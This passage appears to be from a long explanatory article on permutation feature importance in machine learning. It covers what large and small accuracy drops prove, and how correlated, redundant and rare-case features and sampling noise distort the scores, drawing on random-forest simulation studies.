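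Analysts sometimes need exactly these hypothetical inputs. If a sensor fails and returns readings unrelated to the current case, or a faulty database join attaches one customer's income to another's record, the deployed model will receive rows much like the shuffled ones, and the score estimates how much accuracy it will lose. The hypothetical inputs are also useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a lender's formula uses a prohibited field at all, even if other fields carry the same information.

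The causal reading covers interventions on the model's input, not on the quantity in the world. Raising the number in the blood pressure column changes the prediction, but doesn't show what would happen to a patient whose blood pressure rose. Even for an audit, the size of the score depends on how far the shuffle moves the input. Among real cases with the same $X_1$, the feature $X_2$ has a variance of only 0.0975, which contributes a variance of 0.024 to the even mixture's predictions. When $X_2$ ranges over all its values, it contributes 0.25. Both numbers describe the model, but an auditor who cares about its behaviour on actual applicants would want the smaller one.

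Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both the paper that introduced model reliance and the paper by Borgonovo and colleagues that calls measures based on unrestricted permutation "flawed due to extrapolation errors". The earlier paper had already included a conditional version of model reliance. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter on random forest terminology, is only mildly critical of high scores for features that have no effect of their own and merely correlate with an influential one. It calls this behaviour "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance, but warns that it may surprise anyone used to regression coefficients.

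Much of the dispute goes away once an analyst states what the score is meant to measure. Hooker and colleagues explicitly exclude model audits from their criticism, and those who defend the score on causal grounds claim nothing about the outcome. Neither side defends the common practice of running the test on one fitted model and reporting the result as a finding about the disease or market that the model predicts.

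### What a large drop proves

If shuffling a column changes no predictions, every row has the same loss before and after, and the score is zero. So if the score is not zero, at least one prediction must have changed. The two versions of that row differ only in the shuffled column, so the model must use that feature. This holds regardless of correlations, noise, sample size or loss function, as long as the model always gives the same output for the same input.

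The size of the drop gives a lower bound on how much the predictions changed. In classification, a row can go from correct to incorrect only if its prediction changes, so a fall of 30 percentage points means that at least 30% of the predictions changed. For numerical outcomes, the root-mean-square change in the predictions is at least as large as the rise in root-mean-square error. With noise of variance 1, shuffling $X_2$ under the even mixture raises that error from 1.01 to 1.22, so the predictions must have changed by at least 0.21, and the actual change was 0.71.

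Each pair of inputs that reveals the dependence consists of a real case and a hypothetical row from the shuffled table, which may combine values that never occur together in real cases. In the yes/no example, the rule "$x_1$ and $x_2$" does use $x_2$, but the dependence shows only on inputs that never occur.

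## Theory: what a small drop establishes and when it misleads

A drop in accuracy sets a minimum on how much shuffling changed a model's predictions. To trust a small drop, an analyst also needs a maximum. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, argue for trusting small drops but do not derive this maximum. Accuracy could hold steady even if losing the feature's information made some predictions much worse, because poor extrapolation might happen to make others much better. For squared error, a short calculation puts a limit on how much these effects can cancel.

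### An upper limit on the change in predictions

Let $D$ be the root-mean-square change in the predictions after shuffling, so that $D^2 = E[(f-f')^2]$, and let $e$ be the square root of the excess error, so that $e^2 = E[(m-f)^2]$. The identity for squared error then reads

$$S = D^2 + 2E[(m-f)(f-f')].$$

Only the last term can be negative. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is never larger in size than the product of the two root-mean-squares, so this term is at least $-2eD$. Hence $S \ge D^2 - 2eD$. Adding $e^2$ to both sides gives $(D-e)^2 \le e^2 + S$, and therefore

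$$D \le e + \sqrt{e^2 + S}.$$

If the score is zero, $D \le 2e$. An accurate model with a near-zero score therefore barely changes its predictions on the shuffled rows. Many of those rows may be hypothetical inputs unlike any real case, but bad extrapolation cannot have changed the predictions much. Large changes must also be rare, because the share of rows whose prediction moves by $c$ or more is at most $D^2/c^2$. With $D = 0.2$, the predictions for at most 4% of rows can move by 1 or more.

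The table gives the limit on $D$ for an outcome with variance 1.

| $e$ | Score 0 | Score 0.01 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 |

In the bottom row, almost the whole limit comes from $e$, so only a better model would tighten it much. The score is in squared units, so even a score of 0.01, as in the top row, means that a perfect model's predictions move by a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation.

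The limit cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a continuous feature exactly duplicates another column, and a model predicts too high by $e$ whenever the two match and too low by $e$ whenever they differ. The columns match in every real row but almost never after shuffling. Shuffling the feature therefore moves nearly every prediction by $2e$ but leaves the squared error unchanged, so the importance score is zero. Such a model is possible, though few learning algorithms would produce it.

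A negative score, like a model reliance below 1, means that the model uses the feature badly. It does not mean that the model uses the feature even less than a zero score would suggest.

In practice, $e$ can't be observed. The squared error on held-out data is $e^2$ plus the variance of the noise, so it gives only an upper limit on $e^2$. If a model of house prices has a root-mean-square error of \$30,000 and a feature scores zero, the analyst can be sure only that $D$ is at most \$60,000. If most of the error is noise and $e$ is \$5,000, then $D$ is at most \$10,000, but establishing that takes other evidence. One source is the spread of prices among houses with identical features, which no model using those features could predict. A rival model can instead show that $e$ is large. If one trained on the same features had an error of \$20,000, $e$ for the first model would have to be at least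 \$22,000.

An analyst who can run the model can find $D$ without the inequality by comparing the two sets of predictions. The inequality is more useful for explaining why a small drop is persuasive at all, and for interpreting published scores of models the reader cannot run.

For classifiers, simple counting gives a similar limit. Let $r$ be the error rate on the intact rows. The rows that were already wrong can change in any way, but they are only a share $r$ of the total. Rows that go from right to wrong outnumber those that go from wrong to right by exactly the drop, so they make up at most the drop plus $r$. The share of rows whose predicted class changes is therefore at most

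$$\text{drop} + 2r.$$

The analyst does observe $r$ here. If a classifier is right 97% of the time and shuffling a feature doesn't lower its accuracy, the shuffle changed at most 6% of its answers.

Both limits apply to one model's predictions. A small drop doesn't support the stronger conclusions people often want to draw from it, such as that a feature is unrelated to the outcome or that a hospital can stop measuring it.

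### What the model did not learn

If a model predicts the average for everyone, every feature has a score of zero. A less extreme failure can have the same effect on a single feature. Suppose $Y = X^2$, with $X$ spread evenly on both sides of zero. The best straight line through these data is flat, so a linear model doesn't use $X$ and shuffling $X$ changes nothing, even though $X$ determines $Y$ exactly. The limit $D \le 2e$ holds here, but $e$ is large.

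Checking the model's accuracy first, as scikit-learn advises, catches models that predict poorly, but not a model that predicts well overall and has missed what one feature contributes. Even the best possible model can miss a real association if using it does not reduce the loss. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one feature sets the outcome's average and another sets only how widely the outcome scatters around that average. Under squared error the best prediction is the average, so the best model ignores the second feature, and that feature's permutation importance is zero. The feature would still be very useful for estimating how uncertain a forecast is.

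Ewald and colleagues also prove that a zero score shows that a feature and the outcome are unrelated under two conditions. The model must give the best possible probabilities under cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. The feature must also be independent of the other features, both overall and among cases with the same outcome. They call such independence assumptions typically unrealistic, and nobody can be certain that a model is the best possible.

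A small drop can also mislead when someone has built the model to deceive an audit. Mase and colleagues raise this danger for other importance measures that use hypothetical inputs.

### Redundant features

An accurate model can also give every one of its features a score of zero. In a three-feature version of the yes/no example, each feature equals the outcome in every real case, and the model predicts the majority value of the three. Shuffling any one column leaves the other two equal to the outcome, so the majority is still correct and accuracy stays at 100%. Yet each feature predicts the outcome perfectly by itself, and an analyst who deleted all three because of their scores would leave the model with nothing to predict from.

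The scores are zero because shuffling any one feature changes no predictions, but this doesn't mean the rule ignores the features. $x_1$ would decide the vote if $x_2$ and $x_3$ disagreed. Shuffling $x_1$ alone leaves $x_2$ and $x_3$ in agreement, so the test of $x_1$ never includes an input where it matters.

Shuffling several columns does reach such inputs, and the result depends on whether the analyst moves them as a matched block or separately.

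| Columns shuffled | Accuracy, as a block | Accuracy, separately |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 50% | 75% |
| Three | 50% | 50% |

The duplicates need not be exact. If each feature is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others, their majority vote is right 99.97% of the time. Shuffling one column lowers that to 99%. The feature's permutation importance is therefore only about one point, even though it could raise accuracy from 50% to 99% on its own.

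scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* works through the same problem on real data. The task is to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements, many of them closely related. A random forest of 100 trees is about 97% accurate on test cases. On the training data, shuffling any one feature 10 times lowers accuracy by at most 0.012, and on the test data the changes look like chance. Taken at face value, the scores mean that none of the features matter, although the forest is using them to get nearly every case right.

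This happens partly because different trees in the forest rely on different members of a correlated set, so shuffling one member affects only some of the votes. The remedy in the example is to cluster the features by their rank correlations, keep one feature from each cluster and train a new forest. The new forest also reaches 97% accuracy, so the discarded features were unnecessary as long as one feature from each cluster remained. The scores of the remaining features are then easier to interpret.

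Shuffling a redundant feature can still cause a large drop. The "$x_1$ and $x_2$" rule lost 25 points when either of its identical features was shuffled, because one wrong value can change the answer under that rule, while under majority voting it is harmless. According to the scikit-learn documentation, whether a correlated feature can compensate for a shuffled one depends on the kind of model. The internal parts of neural networks can also compensate for one another.

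Some learning methods leave out redundant features. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, tends to keep one feature from a correlated set, more or less at random, and discard the rest, according to earlier work cited by Gregorutti and colleagues. Each discarded feature then scores exactly zero, though the lasso might have kept a different one with a slightly different training sample. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a test for any importance method: recording a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor it ranks as important. Permutation importance can fail that test badly. In the majority example, a single copy of the feature would have scored 50 points, but each of the three copies scores zero.

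### Discarding features by their scores

The danger is greatest when an analyst discards features that fall below a cut-off. *Permutation Importance*, the guide to the Python model-inspection package eli5, warns that a cut-off can remove a whole set of correlated features at once, however useful they are. The guide's own code keeps only features whose shuffling lowers accuracy by at least 0.05. In the tumour forest, shuffling any single feature lowered accuracy by at most 0.012, so that rule would remove every feature.

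A safer procedure is recursive feature elimination, which removes only the lowest-scoring feature at each step, retrains the model and recomputes all the scores. Gregorutti and colleagues' formula for equally correlated features shows why this helps. Suppose ten features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with one another. Each scores 0.012, so a one-time ranking would put all ten near the bottom. As elimination proceeds, each scores 0.125 when three remain and 0.27 when two remain, and the last one scores 0.98.

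In simulations with correlated features, Gregorutti and colleagues found that the recursive procedure did better than ranking the features once and keeping that order. The only earlier comparison they knew of had favoured the single ranking, but it used one real dataset and did not consider correlation.

Shuffling or removing features in groups is the other common remedy, and its results depend on the groups. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to sort 3.65 million objects from sky surveys into galaxies, quasars and stars. They measured performance with macro-$F_1$, which combines the share of each class's objects that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right, then averages the result over the classes. Shuffling three features that describe an object's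 apparent size one at a time lowered macro-$F_1$ by 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005. Shuffling them together lowered it by 0.0021, which is three times the sum of the separate drops but still tiny.

That model also had each object's redshift, a shift in the colour of its light that separates stars from distant objects very well. In a model trained without redshift, the same group of size features scored 0.1422. Grouping the size features accounted for their ability to stand in for each other, but not for redshift, which made all of them nearly unnecessary. Even 0.1422 measures only how much that model relies on size. When Sadeghi and Karami added engineered size and brightness features to the raw measurements, which already included the radius, performance did not improve.

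Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, go further and treat the low scores as errors to correct. To score a feature, they remove every other feature correlated with it among cases of the same class, then train forests with and without the feature being scored. Their main example classifies three varieties of wheat using seven kernel measurements. Compactness originally scores almost zero because it is calculated from area and perimeter, which are also features. After correction, it scores slightly higher, and the scores of area, perimeter and the length of the kernel's groove rise substantially. The score of the one measurement not correlated with any other does not change.

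Zhou and colleagues judge these corrections by what one would expect of wheat seeds, which is weak evidence. Of their two ways of forming groups, one raises the score of groove length considerably and the other does not change it. The uncorrected, near-zero score for compactness is also right for someone deciding whether to calculate it in addition to area and perimeter, while the higher, corrected score is relevant to someone who might not have those two measurements.

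They also advise against using noise as a substitute for removal when several features are involved. Shuffling one column had almost the same effect on a forest's accuracy as removing it, but shuffling three or more lowered accuracy noticeably more than removing them did. They attribute the difference to splits that had only noise columns to choose from.

### Thresholds and rare cases

Accuracy depends only on the predicted class, so it is unaffected by any change in a predicted probability that does not cross the decision threshold. Suppose half the patients at a clinic smoke, 35% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers develop a disease, and a model predicts exactly these probabilities. With a threshold of 50%, the model predicts "no disease" for everyone and is right for 80% of patients. Shuffling the smoking column leaves accuracy at 80%, so the permutation importance of smoking is zero. But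 shuffling changes the predicted probabilities by a root-mean-square average of 21 percentage points and raises their mean squared error by about a third, from 0.1375 to 0.1825.

Whether the zero is misleading depends on how the clinic uses the model. If the clinic acts only on the yes/no answers, the smoking column makes no difference. If it offers screening to the patients with the highest probabilities, the column affects who gets an offer.

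The choice of measure can also hide a feature when the outcome is a number. The diabetes example from scikit-learn lists only features whose mean importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. The list includes sex when the measure is $R^2$ or mean squared error, but not when it is mean absolute percentage error.

Averaging over all cases hides features that matter to only a few. Suppose a model uses a blood test only for patients with a rare condition, which affects 1% of cases and is recorded in another column. Shuffling the test results can change the predictions only for those patients, so accuracy can fall by at most one percentage point, even if the model gets all of them wrong. Shuffling the column that records the condition can lower accuracy by up to about two points, because it removes the label from nearly all the patients who had it and gives it to about as many who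 did not.

A model can fail on nearly all of a small group with little effect on its average score. Sadeghi and Karami's test data included 306 galaxies in a range of high redshifts where the survey had recorded very few galaxies. The model with redshift had learned to label objects in that range as quasars, and it correctly identified only 1.6% of these galaxies, compared with 68% for the model without redshift. The failure had little effect on the overall score because the group made up only 0.06% of the test set. It would have a larger effect in a deeper survey. Data from one such survey included 2,070 galaxies in that range, and a model trained on the first survey classified all of them as quasars.

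An analyst who cares about a particular group should measure the drop within that group. That sample will be smaller, so chance will affect the result more.

### Sampling noise

A feature's score depends on the shuffle, the test cases, and the sample used to train the model. Repeating the shuffle averages out only the first source of variation. In the diabetes example, the measurement s5 has a score of 0.204 ± 0.050, where 0.050 is the standard deviation over 30 shuffles. The error that shuffling leaves in the average is therefore about 0.01. The ± figure does not measure how much the score would vary with other patients.

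That requires the change in loss on each test row. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes an R package for importance measures, recommends different calculations for different questions. Differences in loss across the rows of one test set are enough to test a single fitted model. Conclusions about a learning method require training it repeatedly on different samples. Those samples overlap, so the ordinary formula understates the uncertainty and the test needs a correction. Recommendations for the number of training runs range from 10 to 25.

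A small test set can easily hide a drop that matters. The tumour example has 143 test cases, so each case accounts for 0.7 points of accuracy. Suppose shuffling some feature turns 4% of predictions from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a drop of two points. The change in each row's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.24, so the standard error is $0.24/\sqrt{143}$, or two points. A 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to 6 points. The drop is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a drop of six points, which would triple the forest's error rate of about 3%. More shuffles would not narrow this interval much. Cutting the standard error to a quarter of a point would take about 9,500 test cases.

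A drop in accuracy can be large without being statistically significant. To argue that a drop is small, an analyst should decide beforehand how large a drop would be negligible, then check that the upper end of the confidence interval lies below that threshold. When the analyst corrects for testing many features at once, even larger drops can fail to reach significance, because each feature then needs stronger evidence.

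One of Sadeghi and Karami's comparisons between surveys used only 100 quasars. The estimated effect was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.02, and they attribute the lack of a clear result to low statistical power rather than to no effect. Their main test set, by contrast, had almost 550,000 objects, enough to make a performance difference of 0.0004 formally significant, though they consider it negligible in practice.

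### The z-score test for forests

Breiman and Cutler suggested a significance test for random forests. It divides the average rise in error per tree by its standard error, and a feature counts as significant if this z-score is high enough. In *Danger*, Strobl and Zeileis (2008) examined how the test behaves and concluded that it cannot support any statement about significance.

They simulated datasets of 100, 200 and 500 cases with five features. Only one, a yes/no feature, was related to the two-class outcome, and they varied the strength of this relation from none to perfect prediction. For each setting they generated 1,000 datasets, grew forests of 100, 200 or 500 trees, and recorded how often the test found the relevant feature.

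The test detected a real effect less often as the sample grew, whereas a sound test should detect it more often. When the sample was large relative to the number of trees, the test never detected the effect. Growing more trees made a significant result more likely, even though the user can choose any number of trees and adding more provides no new cases.

Both faults come from the standard error, which the test computes by dividing the standard deviation across trees by the square root of the number of trees. Going from 100 to 500 trees multiplies a typical z-score by $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.2, so a score of 1 becomes a "significant" 2.2 on the same data. But the trees are not independent evidence, since they all come from the same cases. A larger sample lowers the z-score because the variation between trees grows faster than the average score does. In the simulations, the average score itself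 rose with both the strength of the relation and the number of cases, as it should.

A low z-score is therefore not evidence that a feature is unimportant, because a feature that matters can get one when the sample is large and the forest has a modest number of trees. Ewald and colleagues describe an alternative called PIMP, which repeatedly shuffles the outcome instead of a feature, retrains the model and computes the scores. The results show how large a score can get by chance when no feature is related to the outcome. PIMP avoids treating trees as data, but it still cannot distinguish a feature from chance if the feature's score is near zero because of redundancy.

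## Simulations: large drops for features that do not matter

An analyst cannot check an importance score on real data, because nobody knows how the features produced the outcome. In a simulation, the researcher writes the equation that generates the outcome and so knows every feature's role. Hooker and Mentch used simulated data for this reason.

Even then, the equation does not determine how important each feature is, because a researcher could measure importance by the size of the feature's coefficient, by the accuracy a refitted model would lose without the feature, or by how well the feature predicts the outcome alone. These measures rank features in the same order in a linear equation with independent features on the same scale, but they can give different orders when features are correlated. Simulation studies have disagreed partly because they used different measures.

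### Ten features, two of them correlated

Hooker and colleagues generated outcomes from the equation

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which they kept small to make the behaviour of the scores easier to see. Every feature ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and all are independent except, in half the runs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. In those runs the pair has a correlation parameter of 0.9. The method they used, a Gaussian copula, links two features without changing how either is distributed by itself.

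On each simulated table of 2,000 rows, they trained a random forest, a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units, and a linear regression. They scored each feature by shuffling it in the training rows, and for the forests they also computed the out-of-bag score. They ranked the features from 1 (lowest score) to 10 (highest) and averaged the ranks over 50 runs (10 according to a figure caption).

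Going by the coefficients, $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ should rank 1, 2 and 3. The five features with a coefficient of 1 share ranks 4 to 8, so each should average 6. $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ should rank 9 and 10. The true function's score gives this order at any correlation, as the formula for linear models implies.

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ were independent, all three kinds of model reproduced the order, including the ties. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear regressions still reproduced it, but the forests and neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$ as well. Outranking $x_3$ to $x_5$ alone moves the pair's average rank from 6 to 7.5. Ranking above $x_9$ takes a larger error in the scores, because the true score of $x_9$ is 44% higher than that of $x_1$ or $x_2$ ($1.2^2 = 1.44$).

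Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ affect the outcome in this experiment, so the models got the order wrong without giving a high score to a useless feature. Ranks also don't show the size of an error, because a feature that barely outscores another moves up as far as one that scores twice as much. The order still matters to anyone who discards the lowest-ranked features. Hooker and colleagues warn that such an analyst could discard stronger features and keep a set of correlated ones that each add little.

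They then lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8 and tested seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six table sizes from 100 to 5,000 rows, averaging over 20 runs. With these coefficients, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_8$ share ranks 3 to 5, so the average rank of $x_1$ and $x_2$ should be 4. (The paper gives the correct rank as 5 in one place and 4 in another, but the coefficients imply 4.) In small tables, any correlation made $x_1$ and $x_2$ look more important than the three features with a coefficient of 1, particularly in the out-of-bag scores. More data removed this error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, and in that case the average rank never fell below 5. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ always ranked below the features with a coefficient of 1, their average could be at most 4.5, so even at 5,000 rows they ranked above features with larger coefficients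 in some runs.

Hooker and colleagues also scored the original ten features by refitting the model, and by replacing a feature's values with ones that suited the row's other features. On 10 tables of 200 rows, all of these methods moved the correlated pair down the ranking, whereas shuffling moved it up. Moving the pair down is correct if importance means the accuracy lost without a feature. At a correlation parameter of 0.9, $x_2$ accounts for about 80% of the variance of $x_1$, so removing $x_1$ would add only about 0.017 to the best predictor's squared error. Removing $x_7$, which has half the coefficient, would add 0.021. By this standard, $x_1$ and $x_2$ belong second and third from the bottom, and shuffling put them at least five places too high.

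Refitting after a shuffle can still make useless features look important. In another simulation, Hooker and colleagues added noise features, each correlated at 0.7 with one of the ten original features but adding no information about the outcome. They compared a forest trained on the full table with one trained after shuffling the noise features, and tested whether the errors differed significantly. If the test were sound, the noise features would be significant at the 5% level in about 5% of the 100 trials. The rate was well above that in many settings, especially with many noise features. Extrapolation can't be the cause, because the second forest was trained on the shuffled rows. When they replaced the noise features with new draws that kept the correlations, the rate fell to about 5%.

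### How a forest fills an empty corner

In a smaller simulation by the same group, the feature $x_2$ is assigned importance even though it has no effect on the outcome, $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the correlation parameter is again 0.9. The group grew a forest on 200 rows and repeated this 100 times.

The real rows again lie close to the diagonal of a square, and shuffling $x_2$ spreads them over the whole square. Since only $x_1$ matters, lines joining points with the same predicted outcome should be vertical. The forests' lines were vertical where there was data but became more diagonal outside that region.

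The following steps trace one shuffled row through such a forest, with round numbers for illustration.

1. A real row has $x_1 = 0.1$, $x_2 = 0.1$ and an outcome near 0.1. The shuffle gives it another row's $x_2$ of 0.9, which moves it to the top left corner, far from any training row. The correct prediction is still 0.1.
2. In each tree, the rectangle that covers the corner has to extend either down or across until it reaches some training rows, whose average outcome becomes the prediction.
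3. In a tree that made its cuts there on $x_1$, the rectangle is tall and narrow and extends down to the rows at the bottom left. The tree predicts about 0.1, which is right.
4. In a tree that made its cuts there on $x_2$, the rectangle is wide and flat and extends across to the rows at the top right. The tree predicts about 0.9.
5. The forest averages its trees. If a quarter of them reach across, the prediction is $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$. The squared error is 0.04, which is 16 times the variance of the noise, and all of it counts towards the score of $x_2$.

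Trees split on $x_2$ because it sorts the real rows almost as well as $x_1$ does, and because a forest may exclude $x_1$ from the candidate features at a given split. This does little harm to predictions for real rows. A rectangle with $x_2$ between 0.8 and 0.9 contains mostly rows whose $x_1$ is also close to that range, so the rectangle's average outcome is about right.

Hooker and colleagues explain the geometry using potential nearest neighbours, the training rows that could share a rectangle with a given point. For a point deep in an empty corner, almost any training row qualifies, including rows far from the original case in both features. If the data covered the square evenly, the potential neighbours of the shuffled row would be close to it. Even after many cuts on $x_2$, its rectangle would still contain rows with $x_1$ near 0.1, so the score of $x_2$ would stay near zero.

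Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern in single predictions. They took individual cases, varied one feature while holding the others fixed, and plotted the prediction at each value. The curves matched the true relationship reasonably well near the data but could be far from it elsewhere.

### Why both features in a pair can score too high

This explains how $x_2$ can get a high score when only $x_1$ matters, but not why both features' scores rose in the ten-feature experiment, where they had equal effects. Hooker and colleagues suggest that crowding the rows along the diagonal strengthens the pair's joint signal, so trees split more often on one or the other.

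At a correlation parameter of 0.9, the outcome rises by an average of 1.89 for each unit of $x_1$. Of this, 1 is the effect of $x_1$ itself and 0.89 comes from $x_2$, which tends to rise with it. $x_1$ will therefore be more useful than $x_{10}$, whose coefficient is 1.5, to a simplified tree that evaluates features one at a time.

Suppose half the trees use $x_1$ to stand for the pair, with a slope of 1.89, and the other half use $x_2$. Shuffling $x_1$ doesn't affect the trees that use $x_2$, but it raises the error of the rest in proportion to $1.89^2$, or about 3.58. The average over all trees is 1.79. On the same scale, $x_3$ scores 1, $x_9$ scores 1.44 and $x_{10}$ scores 2.25, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ would rank between $x_9$ and $x_{10}$.

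This calculation uses the out-of-bag score that averages each tree's rise in error. If the analyst tests the whole forest instead, the trees' errors largely offset each other. The forest's average prediction is about $0.95(x_1 + x_2)$, and the score of $x_1$ is 0.99, which is almost exactly right. Real trees use both features, so the inflation should be smaller than in this example. But the example fits the finding that out-of-bag scores were distorted most in small tables, where a tree has too few rows to make many splits and is more likely to use one feature in place of both.

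### Neural networks away from the data

In an empty corner, a forest errs consistently towards the outcomes of the wrong cluster, while neural networks' errors vary from one training run to the next. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on data from the two-feature equation. They suspect the errors vary for a reason similar to the one that makes high-degree polynomials swing wildly outside the range of the points they fit, but they did not test this.

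Scatter in the networks' predictions raises the score of a useless feature even if the predictions are right on average. A prediction that is 0.2 too high and one that is 0.2 too low both have a squared error of 0.04, so averaging the scores of many networks does not remove the inflation. Averaging the networks' predictions before computing the score removes much of it, because errors in opposite directions cancel.

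### Earlier simulations

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, had already shown that useless features can get high scores even when the features are uncorrelated. They simulated tables of 120 rows with a yes/no outcome and five independent features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature affected the outcome, the average permutation importance over 1,000 runs was close to zero for all of them, as theory predicts. But with the standard forest software, the scores of features with many categories varied much more from run to run, so in any one analysis a useless feature could score well above the others.

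The cause is the way trees choose splits. There is one way to divide 2 categories into two groups, but there are 7 ways to divide 4 categories and more than 500,000 ways to divide 20. A search through that many options often finds one that fits the training rows by chance. The tree then splits on the 20-category feature often and early, so shuffling the feature changes many predictions, making some right and others wrong. Drawing rows with replacement to grow each tree makes the problem worse.

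In a second experiment, Strobl and colleagues let the two-category feature affect the outcome. They recorded how often it got the highest score of the five features, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. The table compares the standard software with a version that chooses splits by a significance test and draws rows without replacement.

| Chance of a "yes" in each category | Standard forest | Modified forest |
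|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

Hooker and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that shuffling favours correlated features, but the features in its simulations were all independent.

Archer and Kimes (2008), in *Empirical characterization of random forest variable importance measures*, were more optimistic. They asked whether a forest could find the one feature that mattered among many candidates, as in studies of gene activity. They tried 20 levels of correlation and 7 effect strengths. Kimes (2006), in *Quantifying the Effects of Correlated Covariates on Variable Importance Estimates*, a master's thesis that Archer supervised, describes a simulation with the same grid.

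Kimes generated 100 rows with 800 features in 20 sets of 40. Within each set, every pair of features had the same correlation, which ranged from 0 in one set to 0.95 in another. A single feature determined the probability of a yes/no outcome. For each of the 140 combinations of correlation and effect strength, Kimes grew 100 forests of 2,500 trees and averaged the importance scores. The feature that determined the probability had the highest average score in all but 7 combinations, all of which used the weakest effect tested.

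Averaging over 100 sets of outcomes makes this look easier than it is, since an analyst with real data has only one. Kimes compared the forests with logistic regressions on one feature at a time, using the set of features correlated at 0.95 and the strongest effect. The regressions ranked the true feature first in only about 35% of individual datasets, a figure that is not comparable with a success rate based on averages.

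In the thesis, useless features also gained importance as the correlation within a set rose. The true feature's score fell, and the scores of its 39 neighbours, none of which affected the outcome, rose to match it. The model in the theory section that gave equal weight to a real cause and its close correlate shows the same pattern. With 100 rows, the data do little to distinguish the true feature from its neighbours, so a forest splits on all of them.

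Strobl and colleagues (2008) studied correlated features by simulating an outcome from a linear equation with twelve features, the first four correlated at 0.9 with each other and the rest independent. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, reused the design on a larger scale, with 500 simulated tables of 2,000 rows and forests of 5,000 trees. They also calculated how strongly each feature alone correlates with the outcome.

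| Feature | Coefficient | Correlated with other features? | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, $x_2$ | 5 | Yes | 0.82 |
| $x_3$ | 2 | Yes | 0.80 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | Yes | 0.78 |
| $x_5$, $x_6$ | −5 | No | −0.36 |
| $x_7$ | −2 | No | −0.15 |
| $x_8$ to $x_{12}$ | 0 | No | 0 |

Strobl and colleagues found that the scores of the correlated features were "highly overestimated" relative to their coefficients. They attributed this to both the shuffle and the way trees choose splits. A tree chooses its first split by comparing features one at a time, which makes $x_4$ look more than twice as good as $x_5$, although $x_4$ has no effect of its own. Because of the features it is correlated with, a one-unit rise in $x_4$ goes with an average rise of $0.9 \times (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8$ in the outcome.

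Nicodemus and colleagues also found that $x_4$ scored higher than the independent features with a coefficient of zero. The gap depended on how many features a tree could choose from at each split. When only one was available, a tree often had to use $x_4$. When eight were available, it could usually use $x_1$ or $x_2$ instead, and the scores of $x_3$ and $x_4$ fell relative to those of the features with large coefficients. The researchers describe the scores as lying between the results of single-feature regressions and those of a regression on all twelve features.

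Their study also tested whether correlation alone can cause large drops, by setting every coefficient to zero and keeping the correlations among the features. The correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the others, in squared units, which the authors call negligible. The forests hardly learned the kind of spurious rule that theory allows. In this design, a useless feature got a large score only when it was correlated with a feature that had a real effect.

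Nicodemus and colleagues doubt that "bias" is always the right word. Genetic markers that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be correlated, and the aim of a whole-genome study may be only to find the region containing the relevant variant. High scores for markers near the variant then help to locate that region. In a small study that aims to separate real influences from their correlates, the same scores would be misleading.

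### Whether correlation raises or lowers the score

Tolosi and Lengauer (2011), in *Classification with correlated features*, reported the opposite problem. According to Gregorutti and colleagues' summary, the most informative features in a correlated group can score lower than a less informative feature, and the scores depend on the size of the group. The importance is divided among the correlated features, so each scores lower as the group grows. Tolosi and Lengauer called this "correlation bias", although the term could equally describe the inflation in the other studies.

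Gregorutti and colleagues found the same pattern in random forests. They simulated a pair of features like the one in the theory section, with correlations of 0.7 with the outcome and 0.9 with each other, but used four independent features instead of one, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. The forests scored the pair below all four, so a one-time ranking would have put the better of the pair fifth. After recursive elimination removed one of the pair, the other had the highest score.

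They also ran a simulation modelled on Tolosi and Lengauer's, in which the outcome depended on two hidden quantities. They trained the forest on only 100 rows, with 100 noisy copies of each quantity and 50 irrelevant features as inputs. Selecting from a one-time ranking kept about 60 features, while recomputing the scores after each removal kept fewer than 20 and gave a similar test error.

The studies compare scores with different standards, and they hold different quantities fixed.

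| Study | Standard of importance | What stays fixed as correlation rises | Source of the scores | Result for correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
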